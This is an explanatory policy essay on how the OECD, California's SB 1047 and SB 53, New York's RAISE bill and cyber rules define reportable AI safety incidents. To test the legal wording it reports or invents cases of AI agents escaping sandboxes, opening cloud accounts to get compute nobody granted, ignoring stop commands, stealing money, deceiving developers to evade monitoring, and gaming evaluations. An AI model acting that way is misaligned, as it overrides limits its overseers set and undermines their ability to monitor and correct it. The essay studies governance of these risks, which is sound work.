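# Defining reportable AI safety incidents: autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive or manipulative model behaviour in law

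## What a law on AI incident reporting has to define

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a public authority, or a shared database, when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. American agencies have collected similar reports on aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and vaccine reactions for decades. Several jurisdictions, including California through its law SB 53, now place a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models. Each of these laws must define which events count. Two kinds of event have no settled legal description. The first is a cyberattack or other crime that a model carries out without meaningful human involvement. The second is a model deceiving its own developer or manipulating its users.

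Some of the difficulty comes from how developers now build and test models. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do, which the developer usually runs itself or pays a contractor to run. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems, so that a model can attack a practice target without reaching a real one. Developers sometimes switch off a model's usual safeguards for these tests, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. An agent that gets out of the sandbox may therefore reach the open internet with fewer restrictions than any product on sale.

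### Why governments want reports

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and they may prefer to keep a serious failure quiet. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, base their case for a legal duty to report on this gap in knowledge. They add that reporting matters more when a technology changes quickly and experts still disagree about it, because real events can settle arguments that theory cannot.

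Incident reporting is needed even when models are checked before release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that audits will miss some problems and that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly after a model is in use. Testing has also become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities can go unnoticed. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. A reporting duty responds to that dilemma with a fairly light burden on developers, because it produces evidence without telling them how to build their models.

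A government can use a report to warn, to learn or to enforce. A warning lets other companies fix the same weakness before someone else finds it. Learning is slower, because an agency has to compare many reports to look for patterns that no single company could see. Enforcement means using a report to start an investigation or seek a penalty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, puts most weight on warning and learning. It also notes that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers over AI.

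These uses place conflicting demands on a definition. For warning, it should allow fast reporting, even if some reports turn out to be wrong. For learning, it should be broad enough to include events that look minor at the time. For enforcement, it should be precise, because a company that can be fined for not reporting must be able to tell in advance what it has to report. If a statute attaches penalties to a broad and vague definition, companies are likely either to report far too much to protect themselves or to argue over whether the law requires each report.

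### The parts of a definition

Bommasani and colleagues divide a reporting system into the events to report, the information to include, the people who report and the bodies that receive the reports. A more detailed list helps in deciding whether a law covers a particular event.

- Who must report. The duty can fall on the developer, on a company that builds a product with the model, or on the victim. Mandatory duties usually bind businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish. The developer alone is likely to hold the test records and to know which safeguards were off.
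- Which event. A law can describe an outcome, such as a death or a power cut, or it can describe conduct, such as the theft of a model or an escape from a sandbox. Bommasani and colleagues favour outcomes, on the ground that regulators then hear of dangers they had not thought to list. The weakness is that the outcome has to happen first.
- How much harm. The harm threshold is the amount of injury, death or damage that must have occurred. It can be zero. Arnold and Llerena object to very high thresholds because a government will already know about an event that kills many people.
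- In what setting. An event can occur during testing, during the developer's internal use of a model, or after public release. The California study treated reporting as a way to monitor effects after release. Arnold and Llerena, writing a year later, want the emphasis moved to models the public cannot yet use, since developers are likely to be the first users of their own most capable systems.
- What the developer must know. The duty may begin with a suspicion, a reasonable belief or an established finding. If a law covers only events that show an increased risk, somebody must assess the risk before anyone knows whether a report is due. Arnold and Llerena think this gets the order wrong, because the report is supposed to produce that information.
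- How soon. Deadlines run from hours to months. A short one helps other potential victims, but it also takes staff away from containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full account afterwards for cases where a quick report would get in the way, and periodic summaries for many less urgent events.

How a statute joins these parts matters as much as how it words each one. If it joins them with "and", an event that fails to meet one part does not have to be reported, however alarming it is on the others.

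### Harm, near miss and hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to supply a common vocabulary for AI incidents. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks and bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm.

An AI incident, in the OECD's sense, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

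- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to an incident. This includes near misses, as Perset and Aranda state explicitly. They also define a serious incident as one that involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They use the phrase "series of events" partly so that many small incidents can together count as a serious one.

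Two of their clarifications are directly relevant to frontier models. Harm can arise during development, before release, so a test that goes wrong can be an incident. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so a cyberattack whose only harm is the cost of repairs also qualifies.

Suppose a developer is testing a hacking agent in a sandbox. A misconfigured connection that would let the agent out is a hazard. If the agent uses that connection to reach the internet, and an engineer stops it before it accesses anyone else's systems, that is a near miss. If it breaks into another company's servers and the company has to pay to secure them again, that is an incident.

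The OECD uses one word for hazards and near misses, but a legislature has reason to separate them. A reporting deadline can run from the date of a near miss, whereas a hazard may be a standing condition with no beginning. Almost any sufficiently capable model "could plausibly" lead to harm, so a duty to report every hazard would have no clear limit. The OECD's definitions are not binding and leave each country to decide how much of this range to cover. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept them unchanged as the basis for a shared reporting format, whose stated purpose is to let policymakers and organisations learn from harms elsewhere and prevent repeats.

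### Why aviation collects events that hurt nobody

The best-known argument for reporting near misses comes from a plane crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, in cloud, when the crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recounts that investigators then learned another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. An older ASRS newsletter identifies the airline as United, which had recently set up an internal programme for anonymous safety reports. United warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning TWA's.

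Under a rule that counted only injuries or damage, nothing would have been reportable until the second flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding a reporting system and asking NASA to run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976 on the principles that reporting is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent of the regulator. Analysts remove whatever could identify the reporter, and alert the responsible authority when a report points to a danger that needs fixing. The system has taken in more than 2.3 million reports, most of which led to no alert. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. According to the system's own anniversary newsletter, which is the source of these figures, nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

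Collecting reports achieves little unless someone analyses them and acts on them, as aviation also shows. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reports more than 15,200 separation incidents between helicopters and commercial aircraft since 2021, including 85 close calls, recorded in several tracking systems that no one had analysed together. An agency without the staff to read the AI reports it receives would have the same problem.

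Part of the lesson carries over well to AI, because models from different companies can share the same weakness, just as pilots of different airlines fly the same approaches. Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for defeating one language model's safeguards often works on others. The incentives are less alike. A pilot who writes to NASA does so voluntarily, under a promise of confidentiality and without fear of punishment. An AI developer under a mandatory duty reports on its own product to a government that may fine it, so it has more reason to read the definition narrowly.

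### Why cyber-incident rules leave a gap

Existing rules on reporting cyberattacks might cover some break-ins by AI agents. The main American example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

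Four years after Congress passed the Act, the duty is still not in force. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and sent its final rule to the White House for review only on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reported in *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) that the rule was still pending on 11 November. Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that, for now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other federal duties already apply. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Department of War, and publicly traded companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within days.

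The final rule would not close the gap, because it is the victim who has to report. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a company must report when it "experiences" a covered incident, meaning one that actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it and is also substantial. An AI developer might therefore have to report an intrusion into its own network, but this trigger does not require it to report merely because its model broke into someone else's.

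The victim also lacks much of the information an AI regulator would want. It can describe the intrusion from its own logs, but it cannot see the developer's instructions to the agent, which safeguards the developer had removed or how the agent left its sandbox. It may not even know whose model it was. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent five days before OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

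The cyber rules offer AI law a useful idea about harm. Under CIRCIA, a company may have to report an intrusion that causes a serious loss of confidentiality, even if it injures no one. The threshold does not depend on deaths or a sum of money.

### Crime and deception without a settled intention

A duty that did bind the developer would still have to describe what the model did, and the existing legal terms were written for people. Serious crimes generally combine an act with a state of mind. The main federal hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who *intentionally* gains access to a computer without authorisation. Fraud typically requires that a person knowingly make a false statement and intend someone else to rely on it. When an AI agent does the same things with no person directing it, a reporting law can still describe the act, but people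 disagree about whether the model has intentions and what would count as evidence of them.

Arnold and Llerena call deception notoriously hard to define, especially where the definition depends on an agent's "intentions" or "obfuscation". When an agent bypasses a restriction, the same records can support two explanations. The agent may be evading its developer, or it may be using every available means to finish the task without trying to hide anything.

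For crimes, a drafter can ask whether the conduct would have been criminal had a person done it. This reduces the need for a finding about the model's mental state but does not remove it, because whether a person's act is a crime or an accident can depend on what the person intended. The OECD's definition avoids the problem altogether by requiring only that the development, use or malfunction of a system led to harm. However, it does not single out deception, and a model that has misled its developer without yet doing damage counts, at most, as a hazard.

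Deception is harder to define by conduct than a cyberattack is. A law could list things an investigator can observe, such as a false log entry or a monitoring tool that the model has disabled. But models often make false statements by mistake, and a definition that did not mention purpose would make these ordinary errors reportable. Including purpose would reopen the dispute about intentions.

When a model deceives the developer that has the duty to report it, the developer can report only what it later detects, so one with weak monitoring will have less to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem where a reporting duty arises only from a company's own risk assessment: unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it.

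## California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE bill: reporting before harm occurs

Two bills that came before SB 53 would have made developers report some events before anyone came to harm. These were the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill. Their definitions relied largely on whether anyone had requested what the model did, rather than on the model's intentions. Both legislatures passed the bills, but neither definition took effect. The bills show that a law can require reporting without a harm threshold, though much then depends on the wording that replaces it.

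### Four kinds of incident in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it applied mainly to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident", which meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of the following:

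- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it), or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit who can modify the model;
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

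The developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the state Attorney General, starting when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The duty was not limited to publicly released models, so an event during testing could qualify.

In an earlier draft of SB 1047, printed on 16 April 2024, behaviour was reportable only if it was "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior other than at the request of a user" and materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. The other kinds of incident carried no risk condition. Theft of the weights, for example, was reportable whatever its likely consequences, unless the model was exempt. By June, the drafters had removed "sustained" and "unsafe" and applied a single risk condition to all four kinds. The description then covered much more behaviour, leaving the risk condition to exclude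 what the two adjectives had excluded.

The final bill also changed who would receive the reports. Under the March version, developers would have reported to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have published anonymised incident reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final bill dropped the division and the duty to publish, and sent reports to the Attorney General, who could sue developers under the same bill. This made the reports more useful for enforcement and less useful for learning across companies.

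### Crime by a model

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes committed by a model; or any other grave harm of comparable severity. It did not define "mass casualties".

The crime provision applied only when a model acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct also had to cause death, serious injury or loss of property, and had to be something that, "if committed by a human", would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Helping with or soliciting such a crime also counted. The provision therefore excluded strict-liability offences, which a person can commit without being at fault.

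The drafters reached this wording in stages. The April version covered a model that "autonomously engages in conduct that would violate the Penal Code" if a human did it, which would have included minor offences. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), kept "autonomously" but limited the crimes to serious or violent felonies and specified a human "with the requisite mental state".

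That last phrase meant that readers of the June wording had to assume a guilty mind. The final wording leaves it unclear whether to do so, which matters if, for example, an agent wipes a hospital's records while trying to free disk space. A person who did this on purpose would commit a crime, but a person who did it through an ordinary slip probably would not.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident only if it raised the risk of one of the disasters the bill covered, which included large-scale crime by a model. If an agent broke into a company and did $2 million of damage, the developer would have had to report it only if the break-in made a far larger harm more likely.

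### How closely New York followed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, is worded much like SB 1047, and several phrases are identical. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models.

| Element | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | RAISE bill as passed (June 2025) |
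|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | "artificial intelligence safety incident" | "safety incident" |
| Risk condition | "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm |
| Harm that has already happened | Not listed separately | Any known critical harm is reportable |
| Unrequested behaviour | "other than at the request of a user" | Same words |
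| Weights and controls | Theft, escape and similar events; critical failure of controls | Nearly the same words |
| Unauthorised use | Only use that causes or materially enables critical harm | Any unauthorised use |
| Size of critical harm | Mass casualties or, for most categories, $500 million of damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| Human role in a crime by the model | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
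| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |

SB 1047's risk condition required the incident itself to make a disaster more likely, while RAISE's required only that the incident provide evidence that the risk was higher. Under RAISE, a developer would therefore also have had to report an event that exposed an existing danger without adding to it. Near misses often do this. The near miss before the crash of TWA Flight 514, for example, showed that the approach was already dangerous without making it more so.

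RAISE defined critical harm more narrowly than SB 1047. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a crime by the model. The bill had no separate category for cyberattacks on infrastructure and no general category for comparable disasters. If a person directed each step of an attack on a power grid with a model's help, the resulting harm would not have counted, however large it was.

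The description of the human role also changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The first print and an amended print, both published by the New York State Senate, covered a model that "acts with limited human intervention". Only the version that passed required "no meaningful human intervention". If an engineer starts an agent on a task, checks on it twice and approves one step, almost anyone would call that limited intervention. Whether it is also meaningful depends on what the engineer understood when approving the step, and the bill did not define the term. Developers could therefore argue that a small amount of human involvement takes a crime outside the definition.

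RAISE referred only to intervention, whereas SB 1047 also mentioned oversight and supervision. A person who watches an agent commit a crime and does nothing is arguably overseeing it but is not intervening, so under RAISE the event would still have counted as a crime by the model.

### Two small failures tested against the wording

Both bills began with a description of behaviour that covers a great many events, as two invented examples show.

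Neither bill defined "user" or specified how far a request extends, so it is unclear which behaviour counts as "other than at the request of a user". For example, an office worker might ask an agent to clear old drafts out of a shared folder, and the agent might also delete the signed contracts, which the company restores from a backup the next morning. On a literal reading, deleting the contracts qualifies because nobody asked for it. It could be excluded on a narrower reading, because the worker did ask for deletions and the agent did the job badly. The literal reading would cover most mistakes by agents, and might cover everything a model does in an automated training run, where there may be no user at all.

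Losing the contracts for a night does not meet the risk condition, because it does not make a disaster more likely. The developer therefore does not have to report the loss under either bill.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a long programming task. The agent runs short of computing power, so it creates an email address, registers with an outside cloud provider and finishes the work on a free trial. An engineer notices the next day and closes the account. Nobody has lost any money. Nobody requested this behaviour, however, and if the developer had meant to keep the agent off the internet, there may also have been a failure of controls.

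Whether to report it depends almost entirely on the risk condition. An agent with its own account can run programs where its developer can't watch or stop it, and an agent would probably need to do that to commit a large crime unaided. But this agent used the account for the task it had been given, and the account no longer exists.

SB 1047's wording favours the developer, who could argue that an open account raised the risk for a day at most and that the risk fell back when the engineer closed it. Not reporting is harder to defend under RAISE, because the episode is evidence that the model will acquire resources nobody gave it, and closing the account doesn't change that. The developer could still ask what the risk had increased from, since neither bill set a baseline.

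The word "demonstrably" adds a further difficulty. A developer can demonstrate that an agent opened a cloud account, but can't easily demonstrate that this changed the probability of a disaster that has never happened, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. The reasonable-belief standard in both bills lets the clock start before the developer is certain, but the developer must still reasonably believe that there is a *demonstrable* increase in risk, or demonstrable evidence of one. A cautious company would report the account, but one that preferred not to could plausibly argue that it didn't have to.

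The Attorney General might never learn of the account, because the report would depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk, as Arnold and Llerena warn.

### Over-reporting, vagueness and hypothetical risks

A developer could fairly object that such a definition does not tell it in advance what to report. The Assembly committee, which supported SB 1047, accepted that the wording was unfinished and noted in its analysis that Wiener had agreed to refine the bill's terminology further. A developer that feared a penalty and had only three days to decide might also report every doubtful case.

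California's SB 1047 threatened developers with weaker penalties than New York's RAISE bill did. SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that reported a harmless event late would mainly have risked a court order. RAISE allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, whether or not the violation caused harm. A New York developer would therefore have had more reason to report the cloud account as a precaution.

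Supporters answered the complaint about burden more convincingly than the complaint about vagueness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and because the risk assessments resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. A state could probably cope with some unnecessary reports from so few companies. But limiting the law to a few companies doesn't make it clearer which events they must report.

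Other opponents thought the dangers were too remote to legislate for. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in a letter to the governor, and some technology executives dismissed them as "science fiction", as Mission Local recounted in 2026. The Assembly committee had itself said the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It answered that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, a point it took from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE bill in the New York Assembly, told Mission Local that the problem was like national security, where planning before an attack produces a better response than improvising after one.

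The objection is stronger against SB 1047's more burdensome requirements, such as annual audits and the ability to shut a model down, than against incident reporting. If the feared events never occur, developers file few reports and do little extra work beyond assessing odd behaviour. Reports of any warning signs that do appear help to settle whether the danger is hypothetical.

### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive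 data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not. He wanted any such law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Mandatory incident reports would have supplied some of that evidence. His veto message did not mention incident reporting, so the veto was not a judgment on SB 1047's definition of an incident. Wiener has since claimed that the bill would have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

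New York's legislators reused much of the definition the following year and kept a threshold based on computing power and cost. They addressed Newsom's point about smaller models in a small way, by including models trained on a frontier model's outputs if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The bill passed the state Senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The final RAISE Act uses the term "critical safety incident" instead but keeps the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

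## The reporting duty in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of frontier models, defined here as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 covers an event only after it has caused harm, with one exception. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

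### Four categories of incident

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, if somebody dies or is physically injured as a result;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a death or physical injury caused by a loss of control over a frontier model;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

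Only the last of these, the deception clause, can apply when no harm has occurred. The harm condition is particularly unsuitable for stolen weights because the main danger is what the thief does with the copy, perhaps months later and in another country. A developer that discovers the theft has no duty to report it until it leads to an injury, and the developer may never learn of the injury or connect it to the stolen copy.

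However, a single injured person meets the injury threshold for the categories on model weights and loss of control, even if the injury is minor. The Act does not define loss of control.

Catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count.

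### When a catastrophic risk materialises

The Act does not define when a catastrophic risk materialises, and there are two plausible readings. Under the first, a risk materialises only when the feared outcome occurs, which here means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Under the second, it materialises when the dangerous kind of event occurs, for example when an unsupervised agent attacks a power company in a way that could have killed hundreds of people. Any resulting harm would then be reportable, even if the attack largely failed and cost the company only a few million dollars.

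The clearest commentary adopts the full-outcome reading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the triggers in the California and New York bills as including incidents in which a model causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At that time, California's bill used the higher casualty number but already contained the phrase about materialisation. The trade association CCIA also describes California's thresholds as events causing that scale of harm, although it was discussing the definition of catastrophic risk, not the reporting trigger. A law-firm alert, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), paraphrases the category as "any harm" from a catastrophic risk that materialises. This wording seems closer to the lesser-harm reading, but the alert does not argue for that reading.

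The full-outcome reading follows most naturally from the text, because the numbers are part of the definition of catastrophic risk. It also fits better with the other categories, because evading a developer's control is one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk, and the loss-of-control category would be partly redundant if any resulting harm were enough. The drafting history supports this reading too, because legislators removed property damage from the loss-of-control category late in the process. That change would have achieved less if such damage could still be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk.

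There is still a reasonable case for the lesser-harm reading. The category refers to "harm", not to a catastrophe, and the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". One purpose is to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a duty that begins after 50 casualties serves that purpose poorly. But a developer deciding whether it has to report will probably rely on the numerical thresholds.

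The invented events below show how much depends on the reading. They assume that the deception clause does not apply.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights but injures nobody | No | Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| An unsupervised agent steals $40 million from a bank | No on the full-outcome reading; possibly on the lesser-harm reading | Theft by a model is a listed crime, but the loss is only 4 per cent of $1 billion |
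| An unsupervised agent steals $1.1 billion in one operation | Yes | The loss exceeds $1 billion and arises from a single incident |
| A model ignores its operators' commands to stop a laboratory robot, which breaks a technician's wrist | Yes, if this is loss of control | One bodily injury is enough |
| The same model destroys $300 million of equipment and injures nobody | No on the full-outcome reading; possibly on the lesser-harm reading | Loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the damage is below $1 billion |
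| An unsupervised agent steals $30 million from each of 40 banks over two months | Unclear | The total is $1.2 billion, but the thefts may not be a "single incident" |

On the lesser-harm reading, whether the $40 million theft is reportable depends on what else the agent could have taken. If it had access to the bank's whole payment system, there was arguably a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss, and the $40 million is harm that resulted from that risk. If it emptied one customer's account and could not reach any others, there was no catastrophic risk to materialise. Somebody therefore has to estimate what might have happened, which was also the difficulty with SB 1047's risk condition.

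A developer could argue that even the $1.1 billion theft does not qualify, because a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable". Read literally, that requirement excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, although a government would have a great deal to learn from it. A developer seems unlikely to make that argument in public.

### How a developer reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than Cal OES.

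SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. For example, if an agent took over a hospital's medication system and the developer noticed before any patient received a wrong dose, the danger would be imminent, but nobody would have been hurt. SB 53 probably would not require the developer to tell anyone unless the deception clause applied, though other laws might.

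Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, which Cal OES describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Act requires the reporting system to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report if they later learn more, but they don't have to. The Act does not expressly require developers to disclose their instructions to the model or the safeguards they had switched off, facts that a victim cannot supply.

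Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state might learn of a near miss this way, but only if the developer covers it in the assessment and mentions it in the summary.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because few companies train frontier models, Cal OES may have to leave out much of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous.

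The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine for failing to report.

Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal standard instead. The standard can be a law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reporting but that none has become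 law.

### How the definition narrowed during drafting

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the working group that wrote the California study of frontier AI policy, and Wiener drafted SB 53 to implement its recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues published the final study on 17 June 2025. SB 53 mostly follows their preference for defining incidents by outcome, but its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is so high that regulators are unlikely to hear early about dangers nobody had listed.

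SB 53 was considerably broader in July 2025 than when it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, describes the earlier text. The committee's second analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, describes the text that became law.

| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
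| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property damage in the same definition | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What the harm must arise from | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Theft of weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes death or injury |
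| Deceiving the developer | No risk condition | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's general-purpose models | Frontier models only |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |

Halving the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but probably not by much in practice, since Arnold and Llerena's objection to high thresholds applies to both numbers. Almost every other change narrowed it. Under the July text, for instance, the 40 bank thefts in the earlier example would have been easier to add together as one "scheme, or course of conduct". The July text also covered a model that only assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the final text requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

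The committee said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, a frontier model developer, supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week.

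The harm conditions help answer the complaint that SB 1047 was vague, because an injury is usually easier to establish than a rise in risk. But that does not justify the change to weight theft, because the July wording was already precise. A developer that finds an intruder has copied its weights knows what happened, and reporting it could help other developers defend themselves.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition of critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and creates no additional duty to report.

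California separates the agency that receives reports, Cal OES, from the one that can sue, the Attorney General. This resembles the FAA's arrangement with NASA but offers developers less reassurance, because Cal OES can share reports with other state agencies and the Act gives developers no immunity for what they disclose.

### New York and Illinois adopt the definition

New York adopted California's definition under pressure from its governor, Kathy Hochul. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE bill or replace its entire text with California's. She and Alex Bores then agreed to use much of the California text but keep several New York provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE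 Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

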